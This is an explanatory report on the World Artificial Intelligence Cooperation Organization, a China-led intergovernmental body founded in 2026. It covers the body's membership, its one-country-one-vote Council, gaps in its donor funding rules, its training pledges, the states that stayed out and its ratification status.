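In 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and it had 38 founding members by August. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes the original 29 as all southern, but they include Russia, Belarus and Serbia, which few definitions of the Global South would cover.

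WAICO includes many countries that earlier forums left out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, including 13 in Africa and five in Latin America and the Caribbean. Only four of the 37 (Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya) attended the Bletchley summit. SESEC also cites a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half the world's population, although China alone accounts for at least a third of those people.

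The voting rules give small members more power than the rules of many other forums do. According to Sytnik's reading of the agreement in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, each country has one vote in the Council, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus. If all 38 members voted, 26 votes would be enough. China would therefore need the support of at least 25 other members to pass a decision. It also could not block one alone, whereas any member of the BWC can.

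China has other ways to influence the organisation. Its headquarters are in Shanghai, and the Chinese government keeps the official copy of the agreement. Under the agreement, members should consider regional balance when they choose the Council's chair and form the secretariat, but regions do not have to take turns. The secretariat's staff may matter as much as the votes, because they will probably prepare many of the documents that the Council discusses. Sytnik also points out that WAICO has no permanent independent body of scientists, even though it intends to help coordinate technical standards.

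WAICO's funding rules leave room for donor control. Members pay yearly contributions, and WAICO may also accept voluntary funds from governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves. Sytnik found no limit on one donor's share of funding, no compulsory public register of contributions and no separate procedure for conflicts of interest. An AI company could therefore help fund the body that coordinates standards for its products. A cap on each donor's share and a public register would be simple remedies, and a two-thirds majority might be able to adopt them.

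WAICO also offers governments practical reasons to join. Its priorities include training, joint research and matching countries that need AI systems with suppliers. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, or about eight a year for each of the other G77 members. China has also promised centres for applying AI and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. These could be valuable even if WAICO never adopts a rule, but the number of people trained would not measure their governments' influence.

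Some of this work might have gone ahead without a new organisation. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, sees WAICO mostly as a "container" for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. It also notes that WAICO treats safety largely as a matter of giving capabilities to states that lack them. This approach is close to what many developing countries have asked for, but it does not meet the separate need to test whether a new model could help make a biological weapon.

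SESEC observes that it is still unclear whether the members would write standards together or adopt Chinese ones. Most members have limited technical capacity. Chinese companies also offer powerful, cheap models that are free to download, so ministries may become used to Chinese systems before the Council votes on anything. None of the provisions that Sytnik describes would let the Council order a Chinese developer to change a model or delay its release.

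Several of the largest southern states have not joined WAICO. Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* reports that India decided to stay out. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not joined either, and Bangladesh chose to be an observer. Seven of the eleven BRICS members signed. In the declaration from its September 2026 summit in Delhi, the group welcomed the Shanghai AI conference but did not mention WAICO. Sytnik thinks India might join if the organisation shows that its members have real influence.

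Joining WAICO may also put a country's place in other groups at risk. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, in June, and later joined WAICO. According to Sytnik, American officials have since drafted a warning that countries in both could lose their place in the alliance. The warning is only a draft, but a small state that hoped to gain a second forum might have to choose between two suppliers.

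WAICO was still preparing for full operation in November 2026. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first founding member to approve the agreement. Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* reports that Russia's government has also accepted it. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the two dates may have been mixed up.

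WAICO's members have held a first summit in Beijing. Iran proposed an AI ethics department there, and one of its officials said that some other members liked the idea, according to the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Another Iranian official called for action against military uses of AI, although the founding agreement limits WAICO to civilian ones. Creating the department would show that a member other than China can shape the organisation. A vote against China's wishes would be stronger evidence, especially if China complied.
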